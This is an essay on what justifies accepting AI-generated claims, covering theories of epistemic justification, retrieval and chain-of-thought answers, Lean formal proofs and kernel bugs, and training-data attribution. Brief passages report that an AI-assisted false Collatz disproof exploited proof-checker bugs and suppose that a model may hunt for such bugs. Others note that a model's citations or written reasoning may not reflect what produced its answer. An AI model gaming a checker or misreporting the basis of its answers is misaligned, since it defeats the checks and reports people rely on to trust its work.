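# What Justification Should We Demand from AI-Generated Claims?

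## What does it mean for an AI's claim to be justified?

In philosophy, a belief is justified when the believer holds it in a way that serves the aim of believing what is true. A careful person can have a justified belief that is false, and a lucky guess can be true without being justified. Philosophers developed their theories of justification with human believers in mind, but people now get many of their answers from AI language models and face the same problem of what entitles them to accept an answer.

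Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant how much notice her landlord must give before ending her lease. The assistant answers "60 days" and cites a statute. She can check this answer in three ways. She can check the source by opening the statute and looking for the figure. She can look for agreement by rephrasing the question, asking a second assistant, or reading the tenants' association's leaflet. Or she can ask for the assistant's record, meaning how many of the questions people have asked it about notice periods it answered correctly.

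Many tenants will never read the relevant statute. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) notes that lay people lack legal research skills and struggle to verify what chatbots tell them about the law. Often they check nothing, or they check with another chatbot. Asking a second chatbot makes some sense because it takes almost no effort, but it can only add agreement, and both systems may have picked up the same mistake from the same web page.

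Each request corresponds to a theory of justification. Foundationalism is the view that justified claims ultimately rest on claims that need no further support. Coherentism is the view that a claim is justified by fitting with a body of other claims. Reliabilism is the view that a claim is justified if the process that produced it usually yields truths. All three offer a solution to an old puzzle about reasons.

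### The regress of reasons

Suppose the tenant does open the statute. She now believes the figure is 60 days because she read it there. The text supports her belief only if she has reason to think the page reproduces the law in force, and that reason, such as the page belonging to the state legislature, needs support too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives two conditions for being justified in believing P on the basis of E. A person must be justified in believing E, and also in believing that E makes P probable. Someone who predicts Fred's death because Fred has cancer, but has only a hunch about the cancer, fails the first condition, while someone who predicts it from a short "lifeline" on Fred's palm fails the second. For the tenant, the first condition concerns whether the statute contains the figure, and the second whether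 that statute governs her kind of lease. Many philosophers, including some foundationalists, think the second condition is too demanding because it confuses having a justified belief with being able to defend one when challenged.

If every justified belief needs support from another justified belief, the chain of reasons either never ends or loops back on itself. Nobody can complete an infinite chain, and a loop relies on what it was meant to support. So either some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, as foundationalism holds, or no belief is justified. The argument therefore establishes foundationalism only if we assume that justification is possible.

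Foundationalists end the chain of justification at beliefs they call basic. Descartes wanted basic beliefs to be beyond doubt, which on one common reading meant that they could not be mistaken. Few beliefs about the world pass that test ("I exist" is one), and those few can't support many others. Later foundationalists relaxed the standard, holding that experience can directly support some beliefs even though they could still be mistaken.

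Coherentists reject the picture of a chain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Laurence BonJour's answer in 1985 was that whole systems of belief are what is justified in the first place, and single beliefs only through belonging to a justified system. C. I. Lewis had earlier compared the situation to a trial in which several witnesses agree, and their testimony together supports a verdict that no one of them could have supported alone. The standing objection is that a set of beliefs can hang together beautifully and have no contact with the world, and that for any coherent set there may be a rival set, just as coherent, that contradicts it. Most coherentists respond by giving beliefs close to experience a special role, which brings them within sight of a weak foundationalism. (Later work in probability theory has made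 it harder still to treat agreement alone as a mark of truth.)

Infinitists such as Peter Klein accept an endless chain of reasons and argue that it is harmless because people can have infinitely many justified beliefs.

Reliabilists judge whether a belief is justified by the process that produced it. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that the processes people already regard as bad ways to form beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, all produce a lot of error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. More reliable processes also seem to produce better justified beliefs. A person who sees a mountain goat clearly at 30 yards has a better justified belief than one who glimpses it far off, and close looks go wrong less often than distant glimpses.

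Goldman addresses the regress with a two-part rule. A process that takes no beliefs as inputs, such as perception, produces justified beliefs if it is reliable. A process that starts from beliefs, such as reasoning, can't be expected to reach true conclusions from false premises, so Goldman requires it to be only conditionally reliable: it must mostly produce true outputs when its inputs are true. Those inputs must also be justified, so every justified belief ultimately traces back to processes that take no beliefs as inputs. Goldman thought the ordinary notion of justification was too vague to specify how reliable a process must be, though it clearly does not require perfection.

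This structure looks much like foundationalism, and Goldman did not object to the label. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* likewise lists being produced by a reliable faculty among the things that might make a belief basic. The three theories therefore overlap. For example, a tenant who traces "60 days" to a statute may stop there because legislatures' websites have a good record.

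### What a believer can inspect

A source differs from a track record in a way that matters a great deal for AI, because the tenant can read a statute but cannot tell from an answer how often answers of that sort are true. That rate is a fact about the process that produces the answers, whether or not anyone has measured it.

Internalists about justification hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines a strong form of this view, on which a person's reasons justify her belief only if she is aware of them. Externalists reject the requirement. Goldman's theory explicitly allows a person to have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified or being able to say what justifies it. The usual example is forgotten evidence. Most people could not say how they learned that tigers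 are native to Asia, but it would be odd to call them unjustified for that reason. An internalist can reply that they do have a reason, which is that their feeling of certainty about such things has proved trustworthy before.

Goldman also conceded that a reliable process is not always enough to justify a belief. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, make up a story that he had amnesia at that age and that these memories are false. If Jones ignores them and keeps believing his memories, his beliefs still come from a reliable process, yet they do not seem justified. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. So even if the assistant has a good record, the tenant is not justified in relying on its answer if she ignores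 a credible warning that it gets her state's housing law wrong.

On the externalist view, being justified is thus separate from being able to give a justification. Suppose one assistant gets notice periods right 98 times in 100 but can't usefully explain its answers, while another always gives a polished legal argument but is wrong half the time. On Goldman's theory, the first assistant's answers are better justified, but a tenant who has only the two answers to go on may well prefer the second assistant's.

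### Having a reason and believing for that reason

A person can also have an excellent reason for a belief without holding the belief for that reason. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, describe someone who believes something on a whim even though she has fantastic reasons for believing it. She has what philosophers call propositional justification, a good reason to believe, but lacks doxastic justification, which requires that she believe for that reason. Her case lacks the basing relation, which holds between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it.

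Most philosophers who analyse what it is for a belief to rest on a reason say that the reason must produce or sustain the belief. In 1971 Keith Lehrer offered a counterexample that philosophers still argue about. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he comes to believe that the client did not commit the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a long, complicated line of reasoning which shows that the cards happened to be right. He sees that the reasoning is sound, but the murders are so horrible, and the wish to have found a single culprit so strong, that the reasoning alone could never have convinced him. Only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thought that the reasoning nonetheless gives the lawyer knowledge. If he was right,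 a belief can rest on a reason that neither produces nor sustains it.

Goldman was not persuaded. The more clearly he imagined the lawyer basing his belief solely on the cards, the more wrong it seemed to say that the lawyer knows, or justifiably believes, that the client is innocent.

Bondy and Carter defend Lehrer in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, replacing his elaborate story with a simpler one. Brain scientists have tampered with a lawyer so that evidence about her client can no longer affect what she believes about his guilt. She reasons skilfully through the evidence, recognises that it supports her belief in his innocence, and would let it count if she could. Bondy and Carter hold that because she takes the evidence to support her conclusion, she has drawn an ordinary inference and her belief rests on the evidence. They don't claim that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, since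 he could so easily have drawn a different card. But they challenge defenders of the causal view to explain why it should matter that a reason has no effect on a belief when the person has made a normal inference.

Someone who has to rely on Lehrer's lawyer can't tell from his verdict whether the evidence supports it. The lawyer does have a good reason to think his client is innocent, but he would have announced the same verdict if the evidence had pointed to guilt and the cards to innocence.

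McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, turned the causal view into something close to an experimental protocol. An intervention, in his sense, changes one factor and can reach the belief only by way of that factor. The core idea is that a reason is a basis for a belief only if changing the reason would, under suitable conditions, change the belief. Spelled out for a set of reasons, the account has three conditions:

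1. Each reason is a direct cause of the belief. With every other factor held fixed at some setting, altering the reason would alter the belief.
2. Each reason is an actual cause. It makes a difference in the case at hand, once the other causes sit at settings that would not have changed the belief by themselves.
3. The reasons are enough together. Switch off every other direct cause, leave the reasons in place, and the belief survives.

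The lawyer's belief is not based on the evidence, because the lawyer would lose the belief if the cards were taken away and the evidence remained. McCain agrees with Goldman that the lawyer has good reasons but does not use them.

The phrase "suitable conditions" matters because beliefs often have more than one cause. In McCain's example, Sally has good reasons for a belief and also badly wants it to be true, and either would have been enough to make her believe it. She would still believe it without her reasons, so someone using a crude test would conclude that they play no part in her belief. McCain's account counts the belief as based on her reasons because, without the wishful thinking, they would be enough to sustain it and removing them would make a difference. A tester who removes a reason and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the reason plays no part without also accounting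 for rival causes.

The requirement that the cause be direct addresses a different problem. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief, but nobody would call it his reason. McCain excludes it because it causes the belief only through the scald. As a result, only the last link in a chain of inferences counts as the basis of the conclusion. The conclusion depends on the earlier steps but isn't based on them, which some readers find a strange thing to say about a proof. In *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, Flowerree also raises a problem about directness and doubts whether the account can capture features that undermine doxastic justification.

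Passing a causal test does not show that a belief is properly based on the evidence. Silva and Oliveira retell John Turri's case of two jurors who know the same four damning facts about a defendant and both reason from those facts to his guilt. One sees that the facts make guilt overwhelmingly likely. The other thinks they do because of a tea-leaf reading. Both base their belief on the evidence, but only the first does so properly. An assistant could make the second juror's mistake by taking "60 days" from the cited statute simply because it was the first number on the page. The document would have caused the answer, but the answer would be right by luck.

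Someone may find a reason for a belief or action afterwards without being moved by it. Jonathan Kvanvig imagined a politician, Jim, who runs for Congress from irrational motives but gives everyone other, respectable reasons. Jim eventually realises that these reasons are good but do not move him, so he decides to keep running. Kvanvig thinks Jim has made rational progress that a causal account cannot explain. McCain replies that Jim has at most acquired something he needs in order to be justified, and still has to start acting on it. Similarly, a citation attached to a finished answer may give the tenant a good reason to believe "60 days" without showing why the assistant produced that figure.

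### How a language model arrives at an answer

To apply any of this to the assistant, one has to know what could have caused its answer. A language model is a very large mathematical function containing billions of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusted until the function became good at predicting text. When the tenant types her question, the following happens:

1. Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
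2. The function takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again. The loop continues until the answer is complete.

If the input contains only her question, then something in the model's parameters made "60" more probable than "30". What a model can state from its training alone, without a document in the input, is called parametric memory. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls it "parametric knowledge". The model generates the citation in the same loop as the figure, without consulting a law book, so the section number may belong to the right statute, to a statute about something else, or to no statute at all.

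In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program looks for passages that match the question before the loop starts, and the software places them next to the question in the model's input. The model still has the parameters it learned in training, so "60 days" now has two possible causes, the retrieved statute and those parameters, and as in Sally's situation, either might have been enough.

With a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before its final answer. That text becomes part of the input for every later token, so it can affect the answer. For example, the model might write that the tenant has lived in the flat for more than a year, then that longer tenancies call for longer notice, then "60 days". But nothing in the procedure guarantees that the reasoning affects the answer. The question alone may already have made "60 days" overwhelmingly likely. McCain's rule about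 direct causes also works out differently here than it does for Sally, because the early steps are still in the input when the model writes its conclusion and can influence it directly, without going through the later steps. Current assistants often combine these methods, searching several times during a long stretch of reasoning.

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) list several possible justifications for a model's claim. Researchers can trace the claim back to training data, have the model derive it in a chain of thought, have the model cite sources, or use the probability that a well-calibrated model assigns to it (a model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right). They leave open which of these procedures is valid or better than the others. They discuss consistency separately, as part of a strict definition of belief under which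 a model believes a claim only if it also believes what follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. A model that completes one sentence about Germany's capital with "Berlin" and a reworded version with "Hamburg" would not meet this definition.

McCain's test applies to the assistant with little change. We can edit the retrieved statute to give 30 days and ask again. If the answer changes to "30 days", the document makes a difference. If it stays at "60 days", the model's parametric memory is overriding the document, and citing the document misrepresents where the figure came from. The original case is harder to test because the statute and the model's memory agree, so deleting the statute might not change the answer even though the statute would have been sufficient by itself. It is hard to switch off a model's memory of one particular law, but an experimenter can invent a statute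 that appears in no training text and see whether the model follows it. The result would show how documents of this kind can affect the model's answers, but not whether the real statute affected the answer the tenant received.

### Claims without a believer

The vocabulary suggests that the assistant has beliefs, though nothing in those experiments requires it to. Several philosophers think the suggestion is a mistake. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes a common argument that chatbots cannot assert anything, because sincere assertion or testimony requires believing the claim and intending to communicate it, and chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions. Marchal and colleagues name Fricker, and Freiman and Miller, among scholars who deny that AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions in the way that humans do. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) accepts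 that current systems probably lack the intentions that testimony usually requires, but recommends treating them as if they were human testifiers, only as a model for deciding when to rely on them.

One reply accepts the doubters' definition of assertion. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests calling the output "quasi-assertion" if one likes, and then asking whether hearers learn from it any differently. The attitudes behind an assertion may play no part in how its audience gets knowledge from it. If an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee reads it out, why should the same words be anything less when they come from a computer? But the example favors this reply, because an airline is responsible for the announcement whichever voice delivers it, whereas nobody drafted or approved the sentence that the tenant received.

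The doubters do have a point. If testimony requires belief and intention, the tenant cannot take the assistant's word as she could take a lawyer's. She would have to treat "60 days" more like a gauge reading. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that in ordinary conversation people treat chatbots as informants: they argue with them, get frustrated when they evade a question and cite what they produce. Researchers and some professionals instead take a "mere source" stance and treat outputs as data to verify.

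People often ask what justifies trust in a gauge without supposing that the gauge believes anything. Marchal and colleagues set aside the question of machine belief on similar grounds. On a reliabilist view, they note, a system can produce justified outputs without understanding or intention, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. They cite Goldman, but this goes beyond his 1979 theory, which concerned beliefs and which he confined, with some hesitation, to cognitive processes inside an organism's nervous system. The extension to software came later, under the name computational reliabilism. But Goldman also described a use of "justified" for a claim that nobody yet believes, as when a friend asks whether to believe something and is told that she would be justified in doing so. The tenant is in the friend's position, so whatever the assistant is, we can ask whether she would be justified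 in believing "60 days" given the answer and what came with it.

The basing relation, which connects a belief to the reasons it is held for, is the hardest part of justification to apply to AI. Causal accounts like McCain's require only factors that someone can vary, and a model has plenty of those. On Bondy and Carter's account, drawing an inference requires believing that one's premises support one's conclusion, so a system without beliefs can't draw inferences or base its answers on anything. A philosopher who accepts that account can still ask the causal question of whether the statute helped to produce the words "60 days", and answer it by experiment.

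## Can a claim be traced to something that needs no further support?

Mathematics comes closest to meeting the standard that foundationalism sets. A theorem should follow from a short list of axioms by steps so small that nobody needs judgment to accept them. Printed proofs rarely give that much detail, because they skip the steps an expert is expected to fill in. A formal proof includes every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that a computer nearly always does the checking.

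Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most people to produce. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI models can now turn written proofs into formal ones. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days to generate and runs to 13 million lines.

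### How a proof checker works

Lean is the proof checker most popular among mathematicians. In Lean, every statement is a "type", and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". Checking a proof means checking that the object has the type it is supposed to have. Here is a complete example:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
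  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states the theorem: for any statements P and Q, given a proof h of "P and Q", there is a proof of "Q and P". The second line is the proof. Lean checks it as follows:

1. Since h proves "P and Q", its right half proves Q and its left half proves P.
2. The angle brackets combine a proof of one statement and a proof of another, in that order, into a proof of both.
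3. The result is therefore a proof of "Q and P", which is what the first line promised, and Lean accepts it.

Writing the two halves in the other order would have produced a proof of "P and Q", which Lean would have rejected.

A serious theorem needs an enormous number of such steps, and nobody writes them all by hand. Other parts of Lean, or an AI model, search for the proof object and pass it to the kernel, a comparatively small program that alone determines whether it is accepted. The search programs don't need to be reliable, because if the kernel works, a proof it accepts is as good from a language model as from a professor.

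Justification logic is a branch of logic that writes reasons into its formulas. The formula t:F means that t is a justification for F. Šekrst's *Unjustified untrue “beliefs”* considers whether such a logic could help filter out chatbots' false statements. It discusses the axiom t:F → F, which means that whatever has a justification is true. The axiom is safe when t has to be a mathematical proof. If t could be any everyday justification, including a social media post, the axiom would imply that anything posted on social media is true.

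### What remains to be trusted

A formal proof still rests on its axioms. Most mathematics in Lean uses three, on top of the rules of Lean's type system. The first treats statements that imply each other as equal. The second lets mathematicians merge objects they want to count as the same. The third, the axiom of choice, lets them pick an element from any non-empty collection without specifying how. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and Comparator, a tool in Lean's package index Reservoir, takes a list of permitted axioms along with the theorem to prove.

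The axioms need justification too, because Bertrand Russell's paradox of 1901 showed that natural-looking assumptions about sets can contradict each other. Hales offers some reassurance from a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's and, with some extra assumptions about very large infinities, back again. Lean is therefore roughly as safe as set theory. But set theory, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians trust it partly because a century of heavy use has turned up no contradiction, which is a reliabilist justification.

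A proof checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Lean, whose makers advertise "absolute correctness", accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar had published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that passed Lean's kernel. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. A malformed expression there could go undetected and be used to prove a contradiction, and hence anything at all. The developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report.

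The false proof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a second kernel written by a different programmer in a different language. Nanoda checked what Lean had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compared second checkers to a spare car towed on a trailer that breaks down along with the first. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Within days, a search with an OpenAI model specialized in cybersecurity found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and according to de Moura, nanoda caught every one. These mistakes turned up in a deliberate hunt for bugs, though, not in false theorems that anyone had announced.

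By October Lean shipped with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so the developers made another version in a second programming language.

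Asking what supports each justification is a practical form of the regress of reasons. In justification logic, if t justifies F, then !t justifies the claim that t justifies F, and one can then demand !!t. The Lean developers stop when an undetected error would require several unlikely coincidences. That is a sensible place to stop, but it is not a foundation in Descartes' sense.

The weakest point is often the match between the formal statement and what people take it to mean. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean statement that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No one can prove it, so the mistake will come to light. A statement that is accidentally too weak is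 more dangerous. If this one excluded zero but covered only exponents divisible by four, it would be true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it, but Fermat himself had already settled that case.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a self-audit of a website with 26 machine-checked files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

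Checking that a formal statement means what it should can take a lot of work. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones carefully. The author thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. If a group were defined wrongly, it would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. So even with a formal proof, people are relying on the definitions and the theorem fitting together, much as a coherentist would expect.

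### What the Poincaré disproof formalized

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that every smooth four-dimensional space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to it. The four-dimensional sphere is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in five-dimensional space. Another space has the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches the two point by point, and it is smoothly equivalent if some such map and its inverse also have no kinks. A counterexample to the conjecture is called an exotic sphere.

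OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof. The lead paper, *Exotic four-spheres detected by Khovanov homology*, uses an algebraic tool from knot theory to distinguish its spheres from the ordinary one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof instead takes one construction and uses a count of "nonabelian monopoles", solutions to certain equations from physics, to rule out every smooth equivalence with the ordinary sphere. The formal theorem states only that the conjecture is false.

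According to OpenAI's release note, the Lean proof leaves out several of the papers' other results. These include the argument that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, in *Polynomial monopole degrees and infinitely many exotic four-spheres*, and the calculation of a geometric quantity for one of them, in *The exact Yamabe invariant of an exotic four-sphere*.

The statement is short. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), OpenAI adapted it from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. The released code has nearly 328,000 lines, with no skipped steps and no added axioms. A mathematician who wants to know what Lean proved can ignore almost all of it, because a wrong definition in the middle would not change the meaning of the theorem at the end.

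But the Lean proof does not verify the lead paper's argument. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted that the paper used "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Morrison also regretted that this route had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", and invited readers to have their AIs write one. Readers of the lead paper therefore have excellent grounds for believing its most famous conclusion, but those grounds come from the Lean proof, which uses a different argument.

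The same gap can occur within a single paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's September proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A model can repair or replace steps to produce a proof that Lean accepts, so Lean's acceptance does not show that the original argument was sound. They also prove that no algorithm can, in general, resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose. That result covers all possible texts, but an expert can still compare one short theorem with its translation.

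The difference matters in practice. By October 2026 OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code were later retracted because of a sign error. OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Lean code was no guarantee either, since the Xena Project found that for about 38 of 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only the words "with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

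### How a claim was found and why to accept it

Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at an idea from the grounds for accepting it. Hans Reichenbach named these the context of discovery and the context of justification in 1938. The standard example is August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Chemists accept this structure because of how benzene behaves, not because of the dream.

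A formal proof separates the support for a claim from the reasons someone came to believe it about as cleanly as possible. Mathematicians had accepted Fermat's Last Theorem for about three decades when Claude formalized it in Lean, so the answer was known before the formalization began. In another setting, one might call that post-rationalization, or settling on an answer and attaching reasons afterwards. Here it does no harm, because anyone can check every step without asking why somebody wrote it. Lehrer's lawyer believed in his client's innocence because of tarot cards, which made him a poor guide only for people who had nothing but his verdict. If he had published the long chain of reasoning and others could have checked each step, the cards would not have mattered to them.

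Accusations about a proof's origins can therefore be serious without affecting whether the theorem is true. Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, rumors circulated among mathematicians about where the proof had come from. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied them all. Even if the rumors were true, they would not change whether solutions to the equations blow up.

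However, a checker with a hidden bug is safer against honest mistakes than against a system that searches for bugs, and an AI model trying hard to get a proof accepted may search for them. Kumar could not rule out that the model behind the false Collatz disproof had seen the report of nanoda's bug. As long as checkers can fail, it helps to know whether a surprising proof came from a system with an incentive to find their bugs.

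### Where claims about the world come to rest

Outside mathematics, the chain of support ends in an observation, a measurement or a record that somebody has to trust. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) considers two ways the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" could be produced. In the first, it comes from a calibrated instrument with logs, reference standards and later checks that would expose a mistake. In the second, a language model with no access to the sample writes it because numbers like that are common in such reports. The sentence means the same thing and might be true in both cases, but only in the first could a fact about the sample have changed it.

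Reynolds calls a claim "answerable" to the extent that a mismatch with the facts can affect whether people or machines produce, accept or withdraw it. A model trained on text inherits some answerability from the people who corrected that text before training. After training, a new fact can reach the model's answers only through a live route, such as a search, a sensor or code that the model runs. Reynolds predicts that each route will help mainly with the tasks that need it. For example, access to records should improve answers about records more than answers that need a fresh measurement. Reynolds describes how to test this but does not yet have results.

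On this view, a good empirical chain ends where errors tend to show. A laboratory scale still needs support, and we trust it because standard weights would expose a drift and because inaccurate readings cause problems in later work. The tenant who wants to know her notice period is better placed than most, because the enacted text of a statute in force is what makes the period 60 days. A leaflet or a news article only reports what its author found somewhere else, so the tenant has to ask about the author's source as well.

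Sometimes the sources lead back to each other. Eric Randall described a well-known case in The New Yorker in 2014. In 2008, as a joke, a student added the nickname "Brazilian aardvark" to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers picked up the name, and Wikipedia later cited one of them in support of it, although the name came only from the student's joke.

AI makes such loops easier to build. Suppose a model writes a wrong notice period on a website for renters, a second model repeats the figure in an article, and someone then updates the first page with a link to the article. The tenant now finds two pages that cite each other, and neither cites a statute. Šekrst argues more generally that having many justifications for a claim does not establish it, since models learn from an internet full of fake news and common misconceptions. The tenant needs to know whether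 the links ever lead to the law itself.

The history of a discovery also matters more here than it does for a proof. Suppose someone tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the successful test will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. A large team of AI agents can run thousands of such tests overnight, so it is hard to judge their findings without knowing how many tests they ran.

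### Tracing an answer back to training data

When a model answers from parametric memory, there is no retrieved document to inspect, and the chain of support seems to end at the model's billions of parameters. Researchers have tried two main ways of tracing it further, into the training data.

One way to trace a claim is to search the model's training data for matching text. This is possible for the OLMo models because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) presents a tool that finds stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in that data and keeps the longer and more unusual ones. The tool then retrieves documents that contain them and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole answer. The process takes seconds, although the data contain trillions of words and word pieces.

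A match shows that the model could have learned the words from that document, not that it did. The sentence "the landlord must give 60 days' notice" might appear on 4,000 pages, and the model would have produced it even if any one of them had been missing. The page that most influenced the answer might have put the rule in different words, and a search for identical text would miss it. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

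The other way is to estimate influence. The question is how much more or less probable the answer would have been if a given document had counted slightly more in training. The usual estimate is

influence = g(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g(answer) is the direction in which moving the model's parameters makes the answer more probable, and g(document) is the direction in which training on the document pushes them. If the two point the same way, training on the document makes the answer more probable. The matrix H describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists movement in each direction, so its inverse reduces the push in directions where resistance is strong.

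This is much closer to McCain's test of whether changing a reason would change the belief, but it still only calculates the effect of a tiny change near the end point of training. The real intervention would require removing the document and training the model again, which is far too expensive to do for every answer. Even then, the result could mislead. If a thousand pages contain the same rule, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though the model learned the rule from all of them together.

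*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) compared the two approaches using a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of more than 160 billion tokens. The influence method was better at finding examples that affected the model's predictions, while an ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential examples did not contain the fact, but affected predictions by reinforcing a certain name or type of answer. The gap between influence and factual support shrank as models grew and trained on more text. Still, in the model studied, the document that best supported an answer was often not the one that did most to produce it. A tenant who asks "where did you get that?" may want either one.

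### Who gets the credit

Scholars also want sources because citations give credit. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine researchers who use a chatbot to draft a paragraph that closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by someone named Smith. The researchers have never heard of Smith, and the chatbot does not mention her. If they had given the model her paper, the failure to credit her would be their fault. If the model had found the paper through a search, a better tool could have shown the link. But when the idea comes from the model's parametric memory, there may be nobody who can see that Smith is owed credit.

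The researchers may also owe Smith nothing. Earp and colleagues allow that a model could arrive at her idea by chance, and would have done so even if she had never written anything. They think this is much less likely for a paper well known in its field, and output that nearly matches a Bible passage was almost certainly influenced by the Bible. So whether the researchers have wronged Smith depends on whether her work influenced the output, which they usually cannot check. Disclosing that they used AI stops them from taking credit for an idea that was not theirs, but it does not give Smith any credit.

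Lost credit can also weaken justification. In the same example, García found an error in Smith's argument in 1978, and Müller fixed the argument in 1981. Readers who don't know that the argument is Smith's have no reason to look for García's criticism, and may keep relying on the flawed version.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted into a tool for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

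According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

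If both statements by Anthropic are true, they rule out two ways the idea could have come from Copenhagen, but they don't address Mestre's suggestion about human guidance. The similarity of the findings doesn't show that the idea came from Copenhagen, because two groups searching DNA databases for unusual enzymes may well find the same system. Anthropic could repeat the search with a model trained before the Copenhagen team's conversations, and with staff who had not seen the result. Success would show that Claude could have found the system unaided, but not that it did so the first time.

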